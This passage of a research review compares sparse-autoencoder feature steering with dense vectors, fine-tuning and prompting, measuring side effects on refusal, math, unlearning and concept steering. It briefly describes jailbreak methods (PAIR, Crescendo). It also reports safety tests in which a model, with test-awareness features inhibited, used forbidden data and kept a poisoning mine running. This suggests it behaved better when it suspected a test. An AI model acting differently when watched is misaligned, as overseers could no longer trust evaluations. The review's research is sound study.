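Defending against other attacks required much stronger steering. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it gets an answer. Clamping feature 22373 to 6 only reduced PAIR's success rate from 91% to 82%. Clamping it to 10 reduced the rate to 41%, and clamping it to 12 reduced it to 10%, but by then the steered model had lost most of its ability to do math.

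The last two rows of the table show the alternatives that O'Brien and colleagues tried, a system prompt and attention steering. The system prompt instructed the model to be responsible and to refuse further interactions if users persisted in trying to bypass its safety instructions. It barely reduced accuracy, but it raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by only 11 points. It also made the model refuse more than half of the safe XSTest prompts, more than steering either refusal feature alone did.

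Attention steering made 64 of the model's 1,024 attention heads give more weight to that system prompt. Its effect on harmful prompts and its losses on MMLU and GSM8K were about the same as those from steering feature 22373 at 10. It caused more over-refusal, but part of that may come from the system prompt, which is included in this row.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried Crescendo, in which GPT-4o starts with innocent questions and works towards a harmful request over up to ten turns. Across five topics, the attack succeeded an average of 56% of the time without steering, 43% with feature 22373 at 10, 33% with it at 12, and 29% with the system prompt.

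These rates are hard to trust, because a separate set of runs, apparently with the same system prompt, had a success rate of 71%. O'Brien and colleagues see the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to use a language model as a judge. Attention steering's rate of 68% looks worse than no intervention in one set of runs and slightly better than the system prompt alone in the other.

### The same experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

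O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their main result is for a refusal feature clamped to 2.5, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.95% to 59.09% and GSM8K accuracy from 78.85% to 60.65%. (The main table also gives 60.65% for refusals of safe XSTest prompts, but this seems to be the GSM8K score copied into the wrong column. The appendix has 8.00%, the same as without steering.)

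The appendix also gives the results for other clamp values, which change the picture considerably:

| Clamp value | Refuses harmful prompts (WildGuard) | Refuses safe prompts (WildGuard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.81% | 3.07% | 67.95% | 78.85% |
| 0.5 | 63.93% | 3.92% | 67.56% | 83.32% |
| 1.0 | 67.51% | 5.40% | 66.84% | 83.93% |
| 1.5 | 72.81% | 6.88% | 65.56% | 81.43% |
| 2.0 | 76.53% | 8.47% | 63.38% | 76.57% |
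| 2.5 | 79.97% | 11.85% | 59.09% | 60.65% |
| 3.0 | 82.23% | 16.19% | 53.13% | 7.05% |
| 4.0 | 84.48% | 24.97% | 40.04% | 0.38% |

At 1.5, steering was fairly selective. Refusals rose by 13 points on harmful prompts and 4 points on safe ones, while the model lost 2 points on MMLU and did no worse on GSM8K. At 3.0, the model could hardly solve a math problem, and refusals of harmful prompts had risen by only another 9 points. The main result, at 2.5, comes from the steepest part of the decline. The results at 1.5 alone would have made steering this feature look much better.

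Scores on the two ability tests also fell sharply at different steering strengths. At 3.0, the model still scored 53% on MMLU, well above guessing, but only 7% on GSM8K. This fits Raj's finding that dense vectors chosen to do little harm on multiple-choice tests could still lower GSM8K scores. It also suggests that Anthropic might have found a narrower sweet spot if it had tested written reasoning.

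The appendix covers a second refusal feature as well. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped this one to 2.5, the model refused 76.53% of harmful WildGuard prompts, exactly as many as with the first feature at 2.0. This makes a matched comparison possible:

| | First feature at 2.0 | Second feature at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful prompts (WildGuard) | 76.53% | 76.53% |
| Refuses safe prompts (WildGuard) | 8.47% | 7.94% |
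| MMLU | 63.38% | 62.00% |
| TruthfulQA | 67.26% | 52.82% |
| GSM8K | 76.57% | 38.89% |

Both interventions change one feature and have the same effect on harmful prompts, but the second halved the model's accuracy in math. The two features would have looked about equally good if the only tests had been MMLU and over-refusal.

At higher strengths, even the refusal rate becomes hard to interpret. With the second feature at 6, the classifier counted 91% of replies to harmful prompts as refusals, but the model scored under 4% on MMLU. A model that can't answer a multiple-choice question with one of four letters probably isn't declining requests in any meaningful sense, and some of the replies counted as refusals may have been gibberish.

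Several of O'Brien and colleagues' choices could have made the damage worse. Their SAE for Phi-3 Mini was more than a thousand times smaller than the one Anthropic used, so a single feature may have covered several concepts that a larger SAE would separate. They acknowledge that a larger SAE might allow more precise steering.

They also steered at an early layer, whereas most researchers choose one near the middle. They had trained SAEs on every sixth layer and chose the layer whose SAE had the lowest reconstruction error, which doesn't measure whether the SAE's features represent abstract concepts like refusal.

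The researchers took all the candidate features from one refusal of one request and chose the one that increased refusals the most. That feature raised the refusal rate to 97% for harmful prompts and 65% for safe ones. In the same search, feature 20528 raised it to 84% for harmful prompts and only 18% for safe ones.

The Llama experiment doesn't settle whether these choices mattered, because O'Brien and colleagues kept the procedure the same to isolate the effect of the model. It does show that the damage isn't limited to Phi-3 Mini. A different layer or a much larger SAE might still give a better result. The researchers also recovered most of Phi-3 Mini's lost accuracy by steering only when a classifier judged a prompt unsafe.

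### Feature steering in Anthropic's safety tests

Anthropic also uses SAE features to assess new models before release. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, notes that the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview with SAE features, emotion vectors, and tools that put activations into words. The company published results from steering an earlier model with SAE features.

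Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports those results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that a scenario was a safety test, and it may have behaved well partly for that reason. The researchers therefore inhibited features related to this awareness, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content", and ran the scenarios again.

In one scenario, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out and explained why. With the feature inhibited, it used the data and wrote that this violated the policy. In another scenario, it managed a mine that was polluting nearby villages' water. The unsteered model identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part, while the steered model kept production going after learning that people were being poisoned.

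Overall, inhibiting these features made unethical behaviour more common, but never more common than it was in two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

The meaning of this result depends on how selective the steering was. If inhibiting the feature removed only the suspicion of being tested, the result suggests that the model would behave somewhat worse outside of tests. But a feature for suspicious content might also help the model detect shady requests, and inhibiting it would then lead to more misconduct even if suspicion of being tested played no role.

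Anthropic looked for evidence that doesn't depend on steering. Using an earlier snapshot of the model, the researchers took 1,000 replies to 100 test scenarios and checked whether the features' natural activations predicted which replies were unethical. The activations did so slightly better than chance, even among replies that didn't mention a test. This suggests that the features have some influence on ordinary behaviour, but the researchers stress that it is weak, and it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

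The effect on behaviour didn't carry over to the next model Anthropic tested this way. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that the company steered Claude Opus 4.5 with SAE features and with dense vectors. The model became less likely to mention being tested, but its rate of misaligned behaviour hardly changed. Hua, who has run similar experiments, guesses that a change in training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

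A commenter replied to Hua that steering might make a model mention a test less often without reducing its suspicion that it is being tested. For example, steering could make the model less willing to say controversial things or less aware of what influences its decisions. Hua thought that spoken and unspoken awareness of being tested would probably fall together, especially with vectors built from contrasting prompts.

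## Do coarser interventions do more damage for the same effect?

Most experiments that compare the methods directly don't find that dense steering vectors or fine-tuning do more damage than a push along a single SAE decoder direction, even though a dense vector may combine hundreds of SAE features and fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. But few of these experiments measure the damage at settings where both methods change the target behaviour equally, and most leave out the behaviours that dense vectors disturb most.

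### What goes into a dense steering vector

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular method for computing a dense vector. The method starts with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or changed, one question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, where answer A is yes and answer B is no.

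The researchers make two copies of each question and end them with different letters. They run the model on both copies, record the activation at the letter, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

Here N is the number of questions and a is the activation at the chosen layer. The method steers the model by adding a multiple of v to the activation at every token after the user's prompt.

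The subtraction removes whatever the two copies share, such as the topic of the question. Averaging over pairs then removes most of the differences that vary at random. But any difference that is consistent across most pairs stays in the vector, even if it isn't part of the behaviour.

The letters are a simple example, because an activation recorded at "A" always differs from one recorded at "B". If A is the corrigible answer in half of the pairs, this difference cancels in the average. If A is the corrigible answer in 60% of them, those pairs contribute "A minus B" and the other 40% contribute "B minus A", so the vector keeps 0.2 times the difference between the two letters.

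Shuffling the letters solves that problem, but it doesn't help with attributes of the answers themselves. In the question about slang, the corrigible answer is also the one that agrees with the user. If this is true of most of the questions, the vector will include a component for agreeing, and steering with it could make the model more agreeable in general. More questions of the same kind wouldn't remove this component, because it points the same way every time. (Decoder directions aren't immune either, since absorption also mixes concepts that tend to occur together.)

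Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors for seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and concluded that steering barely affects general ability. They tested this on 570 MMLU questions, each cut down to two options. Without steering, the 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. This average ranged from 0.59 to 0.65 when they added one of the vectors, and from 0.57 to 0.64 when they subtracted one.

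These changes are larger than they look, because a model that guessed would score about 0.5. The worst drop came from subtracting the hallucination vector to make the model more factual, which removed nearly half of the model's lead over guessing. Stronger steering also made the model's writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so the researchers limited the strength.

They also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same questions, which allows a comparison with a still coarser method. Fine-tuning raised the average corrigibility grade that GPT-4 gave the model from 2.82 to 6.49, while steering raised it only to 4.70. For flattery, steering raised the grade from 0.58 to 1.26, but fine-tuning lowered it to zero, although it was meant to raise it. The paper gives MMLU scores only for steering, so it doesn't show which method did more damage.

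### Why an SAE can't simply list the contents

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that feeding a dense vector to an SAE's encoder and reading off the active features gives misleading results. This is the obvious method to try, because an SAE should be able to identify the features in a dense vector if the vector is a mixture of them.

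They used the recipe above to compute a corrigibility vector at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, and encoded it with one of Google's published SAEs. Then they encoded a zero vector. The two lists of features were almost the same. The top feature had an activation of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zero vector, and the second had 36.34 and 35.94. Since a zero vector contains no features, the first list mostly reflected the SAE.

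This happens because the encoder computes feature activations as σ(vW_enc + b_enc), and a steering vector v is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the learned offset b_enc outweighs vW_enc. Making the vector longer doesn't solve the problem, because ordinary activations contain components that are present whatever the text is about, and the SAE's offsets cancel them. A steering vector made by subtracting one activation from another lacks those components, but the encoder still adds the offsets.

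SAEs also can't give a feature a negative activation. A corrigibility vector may work partly by turning features down, and Mayne and colleagues found that 51.2% of the features active in either set of prompts were more active with the uncorrigible answers. If the vector turns a feature down, the encoder gives that feature an activation of zero, which makes it look irrelevant.

The encoder can even attribute part of a steering vector to the wrong feature. In one case, a feature was strongly active with the uncorrigible answers, and its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with that of a second feature, which was rarely active in either set of prompts. Pushing away from the first direction is almost the same as pushing towards the second, so the encoder listed the second feature as part of the vector.

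The researchers suggest encoding the activations for the two sets of prompts separately, then subtracting. This would give the SAE the kind of input it was trained on and allow negative values, but they left testing this for later work.

We can't measure how broad a dense vector is by counting the features that the encoder lists. There is some evidence that dense vectors contain unneeded parts. Mayne and colleagues mention earlier work on GPT-2 XL in which removing seemingly irrelevant features from a vector sometimes improved steering. However, that work also relied on the encoder to identify the vector's features.

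### How dense vectors change other behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured how much dense steering changes behaviours it isn't aimed at. They applied five methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In separate experiments, they tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less, or show less social bias. Each time, they also tested the other behaviours covered by a collection of 17 datasets, including flattery, political views, moral judgement and reasoning.

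They call the unintended changes entanglement and calculate it as

E = √[(1/n) Σ (score with steering − score without steering)²]

where n is the number of datasets that the steering wasn't aimed at. Squaring makes large changes count for more, and it makes improvements count as much as losses. For example, if steering changes one dataset out of four by 20 points and leaves the others alone, E is 10. If it changes all four by 5 points, E is only 5, although the average change is the same.

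The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviour, which includes flattery, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. For the most affected group of behaviours, entanglement was above 10% in Llama and around 5% in the other two models. The worst deterioration in a social behaviour was 76%.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every model. If reasoning had been the only thing tested, the steering would have seemed to have no side effects. Both reasoning tests were multiple-choice, so they could have missed the kind of loss that Raj found when steered models had to write out their math.

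Some of the changes are hard to explain. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering Llama to comply with harmful requests also made it agree with toxic statements much more often and made it worse at moral judgement, but the same intervention had almost no such effect on Qwen.

The way a vector is applied seems to matter a lot. Three of the five methods start from a difference of averages. CAA adds it to the activations, as Panickssery and colleagues did. DIM deletes the direction from the activations instead, and ACE combines deletion with a fixed offset. Siu and colleagues divided each method's intended effect by its entanglement. For compliance with harmful requests, the results were:

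| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ACE (delete, with an offset) | 7.72 | 9.40 |
| DIM (delete) | 6.50 | 4.48 |
| CAA (add) | 0.87 | 0.16 |

A low ratio can mean that a method did a lot of damage or that it hardly worked. The methods also use different example prompts and edit different layers. Even so, a gap this wide makes it hard to generalize about the side effects of dense vectors.

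By default, the researchers rejected any direction that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering towards harmful compliance and against hallucination worked at least as well, but entanglement more than doubled in most cases. Much of the entanglement therefore seems to come with broad changes to the model's behavior, which a simple filter can limit.

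None of the five methods uses an SAE, so we don't know whether steering with a single feature would also have changed the models' political leanings. Anthropic found that steering Claude 3 Sonnet with a political neutrality feature also shifted its answers about immigration.

### Five hundred concepts

The largest head-to-head comparison is *AxBench*, which tested SAEs, dense vectors, fine-tuning and prompting on the same 500 concepts, at two layers each in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For every concept, the model answered ten everyday instructions while one of the methods was used to bring the concept into its answers. Louapre borrowed the scoring from *AxBench*, which grades each answer on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is.

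The concepts were the labels of SAE features on Neuronpedia. This helps the SAE because every concept has a feature that is supposed to match it, while the other methods had to learn each concept from 144 examples, half of them answers that GPT-4o mini had written to include it. But the labels were machine-written, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, the SAE will fail on that concept because the feature represents something else.

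They tried each steering method at 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to adjust. The table shows the average scores for the main methods:

| Method | Average | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
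| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

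The SAE's scores are very low on a scale that goes up to 2. If every answer scored either 0 or 1.5, an average of 0.165 would mean that about one answer in nine succeeded.

Difference-of-averages vectors beat the SAE in all four columns, but only narrowly in the later layers. In the 9B model, they scored better on 64% of the concepts at layer 20 and 52% at layer 31, counting a tie as half a win. The linear probe and the supervised steering vector are also dense vectors, but they did worse than the SAE, so whether a dense vector beats the SAE depends on how it is computed.

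ReFT-r1 is the most interesting case for the question of damage. Like SAE steering, it adds a multiple of one vector at one layer, but it learns that vector from labelled examples, without any constraint to stay close to a single SAE feature. On average, it scored more than three times as high as SAE steering.

Wu and colleagues also varied the steering strength and plotted the concept grade against the instruction-following grade. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. At any given level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1, the coarser direction, had the highest concept grade of the steering methods. This is close to a matched comparison in which the side effect is failure to follow the instruction.

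ReFT-r1's advantage may come partly from its training examples. To give the SAE a similar advantage, Wu and colleagues used the same examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept. The SAE's average score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so choosing features by how well they detect a concept didn't improve steering.

A bigger limitation is that *AxBench* doesn't test unrelated abilities, such as math and factual knowledge, or check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Its grades for fluency and instruction-following capture some damage, but only when the damage shows up in an answer of at most 128 tokens to an everyday request. An intervention like O'Brien and colleagues' second refusal feature, which halved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in math, could do well on this benchmark.

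The same gap affects the coarse methods. LoRA may have introduced the concepts reliably while also making the model forget some history, and the scores wouldn't show that loss. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that other methods steer better than SAE features with automatic labels, but much weaker evidence about which methods do less damage elsewhere.

### Were the labels to blame?

Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had been unfair to SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball".

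They treated each feature as a detector for each tag, predicting that a post had the tag if the feature was active on a large enough share of the post's tokens. They scored these predictions with a version of F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the posts with the tag and few without it, adjusted to make common and rare tags comparable. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept up to 50 of the best matches.

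They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these features and graded the outputs in the same three ways. In several cases, the overall score was about as high as LoRA's in *AxBench*, but still lower than the score for prompting.

This is a real improvement, and one of their checks suggests that it comes from the features and labels. When they steered with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels, they got roughly the same low scores as Wu and colleagues. The new labels don't explain the whole gain, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. Some SAE features clearly steer much better than average.

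However, the two papers test different things. *AxBench* starts with a concept and measures how well each method can steer a model toward it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with the SAE and look for concepts that it represents well. Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball needs a good baseball feature, and an excellent dinosaur feature won't help. Jørgensen and Hansen's results therefore show what an SAE can do at its best, which may not be what a user with a particular goal will get.

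The comparison with LoRA is also weaker than it sounds, because LoRA was not run on the new labels. Its score comes from the earlier paper, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, in which case the SAE would still be behind.

Tuning the strength separately for each feature probably doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen say the earlier work used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength independently for each concept. The newer paper did use 20 instructions per feature instead of ten, which should make the choice of strength more reliable.

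With well-chosen features, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept grade. The overall score combines that grade with only two others, fluency and following the instruction, so most of the gap in overall score must come from side effects that lowered those two grades.

In one of their examples of these side effects, they turned up a feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It correctly answered "Bonsoir" but then warned against excessive drinking, and the answer scored 1.5 out of 2. When they turned up a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model gave a guide to Beijing, which scored zero because it ignored the question.

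Some of the zeros were probably mistakes by the AI judge. When steered with a feature for Spain, the model wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it no credit for the concept. In a small trial, students tended to give some higher grades than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs, so their evidence in favor of SAEs comes from one model.

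Choosing several features automatically hasn't closed the gap with prompting either. Goodfire's Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny", has a model write examples with and without that quality, and finds a set of SAE features and strengths that separates them. An informal test in January 2025 compared Auto Steer with adding the description to the prompt, using two Llama models and ten goals with 30 prompts each. Prompting changed the behaviour at least as much in most cases and left the answers coherent, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Using both changed the behaviour most but still lowered coherence.

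This was a small test with a single AI judge, and Goodfire has updated the tool since. The test also didn't adjust the two methods to have the same effect, but this matters little here because a method that has less effect and does more damage would presumably still do worse in a matched comparison.

### Removing knowledge

SAEs might be better suited to suppressing a concept than to promoting one, because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens and an edit can leave those tokens unchanged. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) tests whether SAE steering can make models forget hazardous biology, and compares it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes the weights in three layers to change the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping its activations on Wikipedia text the same.

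The researchers measured forgetting with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only the questions that the original model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options. To measure side effects, they tested accuracy on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects such as US history and geography, filtered in the same way. They also measured the added loss on ordinary web text, meaning how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

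They clamped each chosen feature to a negative value but, unlike an ordinary negative clamp, theirs changed only the tokens where the feature was active. If the feature's activation is z and the clamp is −c, the edit is:

h' = h − (c + z)d when z is above zero, and h' = h otherwise

The first experiment used Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, and a single feature for evolution and natural selection. The researchers looked closely at one question, about antibiotic resistance in captive bats. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. When the feature was clamped to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 99%. The feature's natural maximum on this kind of text was about 11.

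Clamping the feature added very little loss on web text up to that point, and accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions didn't fall at any clamp down to −30. When the researchers tried other features that were active on the same prompt, some did nothing and some changed the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere.

This is one of the clearest results for a single feature, but it is a case study of one question. The MMLU test was also lenient because it used only 97 questions, all of which the model could answer correctly with the answer choices in any order. A small loss of knowledge might therefore not have changed any answers.

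In a wider test on Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 features to values from −1 to −100. They chose features that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia. They then plotted each side effect against how much hazardous biology the model had unlearned, and did the same for RMU at several settings.

SAE steering could make the model forget roughly as much as RMU did. At similar levels of forgetting, it harmed the model's answers to unrelated questions more than RMU did, but increased the loss on web text less.

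Both results could arise because the edit changes nothing unless one of the chosen features is active. These features should rarely be active in ordinary web text, but exam questions may activate them more often, even when they cover other subjects. When Farrell and colleagues tried another way of choosing features, they added a step to remove features related to the multiple-choice format. RMU changes the weights, so it can shift the model's predictions slightly on any text.

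The extra damage in the second experiment could have come from its different model, layer or SAE rather than from using many features instead of one. Within that experiment, clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to the MMLU results.

Even the difference in loss doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. Moving an activation by the same amount along each of fifty perpendicular feature directions shifts it more than twice as far as doing so along ten, so the broader intervention was probably also stronger whenever many of its features were active together.

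Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the decoder directions themselves caused the forgetting. They still used the chosen features' activations to determine when to intervene, but replaced each decoder direction with that of a random feature. With random directions, Gemma 2 2B forgot much less and the added loss was higher, so the directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well.

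That second result weakens the case for precise steering. In the older model, which produced the cleanest example, a large push at the right moment may have been enough to spoil the answer, whatever the push represented. If so, the intervention was selective because the encoder found the relevant tokens. But the researchers ran this control on a group of features, so it doesn't show that the evolution feature worked this way.

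RMU may work in a similar way. Arditi and Chughtai, whose analysis Farrell and colleagues cite, recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge by removing a single direction from the activations of a model trained with RMU. They suggested that RMU partly teaches the model to detect hazardous prompts and then add a large vector that overwrites its activations. If so, RMU partly does something like SAE steering, although it looks coarser because it edits weights, and neither method erases the knowledge from the weights.

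Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the ways of intervening with them would have to improve before they could match fine-tuning for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continued this research.

### Breadth or strength?

Three of the comparisons between coarser methods and one or a few SAE features are at least roughly matched for effect. In *AxBench*, ReFT-r1 brought out concepts better than SAE features at the same level of instruction-following. In Farrell and colleagues' test, RMU produced similar forgetting to SAE features and harmed answers to unrelated questions less, but it harmed the prediction of web text more. On Phi-3 Mini, attention steering happened to raise refusals about as much as clamping the main refusal feature to 10, and it lowered accuracy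 by about the same amount.

Steering with a single feature or a small set does not clearly do better in any of these comparisons. This is evidence against the claim that changing fewer features is enough to keep side effects low. It doesn't show that broader interventions are harmless, because the methods also differ in how they choose a direction, where they apply it, and how much data about the target they use.

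The other comparisons provide less evidence about damage. The main scores in *AxBench* use each method's best steering strength, so the methods differ in both effect and side effects. Jørgensen and Hansen compare their features with a LoRA score measured on different concepts. Siu and colleagues measured the widest range of side effects but did not test SAEs.

Damage is more consistently linked to steering strength. Stronger steering reduced instruction-following for every method in *AxBench*, and Panickssery and colleagues found that it made the writing worse with dense vectors. Steering with refusal features in Phi-3 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B also did more damage at higher strengths. In these cases, the direction stayed the same while the strength changed, so breadth at the steered layer can't explain the extra damage.

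No one in these experiments varied the breadth of a push while holding its strength constant, though this wouldn't be hard to do. With features at right angles, a push of length 10 could go entirely into one feature, or be split across four features at 5 each or 25 features at 2 each. Measuring the effect and the damage of each version at several lengths would show whether spreading a push over more features does more damage for the same effect. The tests would need to include flattery and political views, where dense vectors caused some of their largest unintended changes.

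## Does choosing a different feature reduce the side effects?

Choosing a different feature can reduce the side effects. O'Brien and colleagues found two refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B that raised refusals of harmful prompts by exactly the same amount, but one barely affected the model's math accuracy while the other halved it. It is hard to know in advance which feature to pick. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose, but they have mostly tested whether the chosen features steer better, and a feature that steers better doesn't necessarily do less damage.

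### Features that detect and features that produce

People usually choose a feature by its label, which describes the text that activates it. But steering uses the feature's decoder direction, and the effect depends on how later layers respond to it. A feature that is active on the word "primary" may encode that the last word was "primary", which helps later layers predict "school". Pushing along its direction would make the model write as if it had just read "primary", without writing that word.

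*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that behaves much like this. At low and medium strengths it had no visible effect, and at a high strength the model mostly repeated "school". A hair feature at layer 22 worked far better. At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

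Arad and colleagues call the first kind an input feature and the second an output feature. To tell them apart, they use the logit lens, which multiplies a decoder direction by the model's output weights as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and they keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as a list, ℓ. They then collect 20 to 100 sentences that activate the feature and take the token in each sentence on which it is most active. If T is the set of these tokens, the input score is:

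S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer it strongly with the feature. They find the token in ℓ that the model now considers most likely, and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the difference that steering makes:

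S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering)

Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens. Without steering, the most likely hair-related token has rank 5,000 and a probability of 0.00001, so P is about 0.00001. With steering, "hair" has rank 1 and a probability of 0.8, so P and the output score are both about 0.8. If steering with the "primary" feature instead makes "school" almost certain and leaves "primary" at rank 100 with a probability of 0.0001, P is about 0.0001 and the output score is close to zero. The rank hardly changes P in either case, so the score is roughly the probability of the most likely token on the list under steering.

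The hair feature had an output score of 0.808 and an input score of 0, while the "primary" feature had an output score of 0.000005 and an input score of 0.822.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input features dominated the first half of each model and output features the last third, and few features scored highly on both. Features in the middle layers, where researchers usually steer, tended to score low on both. These features could still be useful. A refusal feature, for example, could change a whole reply without making any one word much more likely, and so get a low output score.

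The activation statistics used to choose features can also greatly overstate the features' effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) picked the ten active features with the largest statistical coefficients for each task. In each model, the coefficient was, at the median, more than a hundred times larger than the effect of steering with small steps.

### Filtering by the output score

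Arad and colleagues first counted how many tokens from ℓ appeared in 20-token continuations. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no real difference. This test is partly circular because the output score also measures how likely those tokens become.

A better test used *AxBench* and its grades for concept, instruction-following and fluency. These are the average scores for Gemma 2 9B, out of 2:

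| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that compares their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in the original *AxBench* paper. The strictest filter multiplied their own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

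Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions or because language-model judges are inconsistent. The order of averaging may also have contributed. They averaged each grade over five answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas *AxBench* takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Averaging first never gives a lower score, and it would have more than doubled Louapre's score.

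Filtering also changes which concepts are included in the average. The higher average for the remaining features doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature fails the filter.

The output-score filter also doesn't always work. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested it on 500 *AxBench* concepts in Gemma 2 2B, alongside a new filter based on descriptions of both what activates a feature and what steering with it does. Averaged over every possible share of features kept, the new filter scored 30.5% higher than the output-score filter and 23.2% higher than no filter. This implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

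It's harder to say whether filtering reduces side effects, because Arad and colleagues report only the combined *AxBench* score. That score rises if answers become more fluent or follow instructions better, so some of the improvement could be reduced damage. But it also rises if the concept appears more often.

The filter could even increase the average damage. Arad and colleagues chose a steering strength for each feature, and for input features such as those for engineers and machines, the best strength was the weakest they tried. The text then showed no sign of steering, so these features probably had few side effects. Removing them leaves the features that change the text, including any that change it in unwanted ways.

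On the other hand, an output feature may need weaker steering for the same effect, which should reduce the damage. Testing this would require comparing the damage from different features when their steering effects are equal. Arad and colleagues didn't make that comparison or test whether steering with the selected features harmed unrelated abilities.

The output score does not penalize damage. Arad and colleagues compute it at a steering factor of 10, which is higher than the best factors for their example output features (between 1.6 and 6). At a high strength, the hair feature made the model write "hair" over and over, which is a failure but would get an excellent output score.

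Another problem is that features with high input and output scores tend to produce words that often appear next to the intended one. When Arad and colleagues steered with a feature whose top token was "contact", the model kept writing "lenses", and a feature for "missions" produced "statement". The output score doesn't penalize this, because "lenses" and "statement" are also on the features' lists of 20 tokens.

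### Does a clear meaning help?

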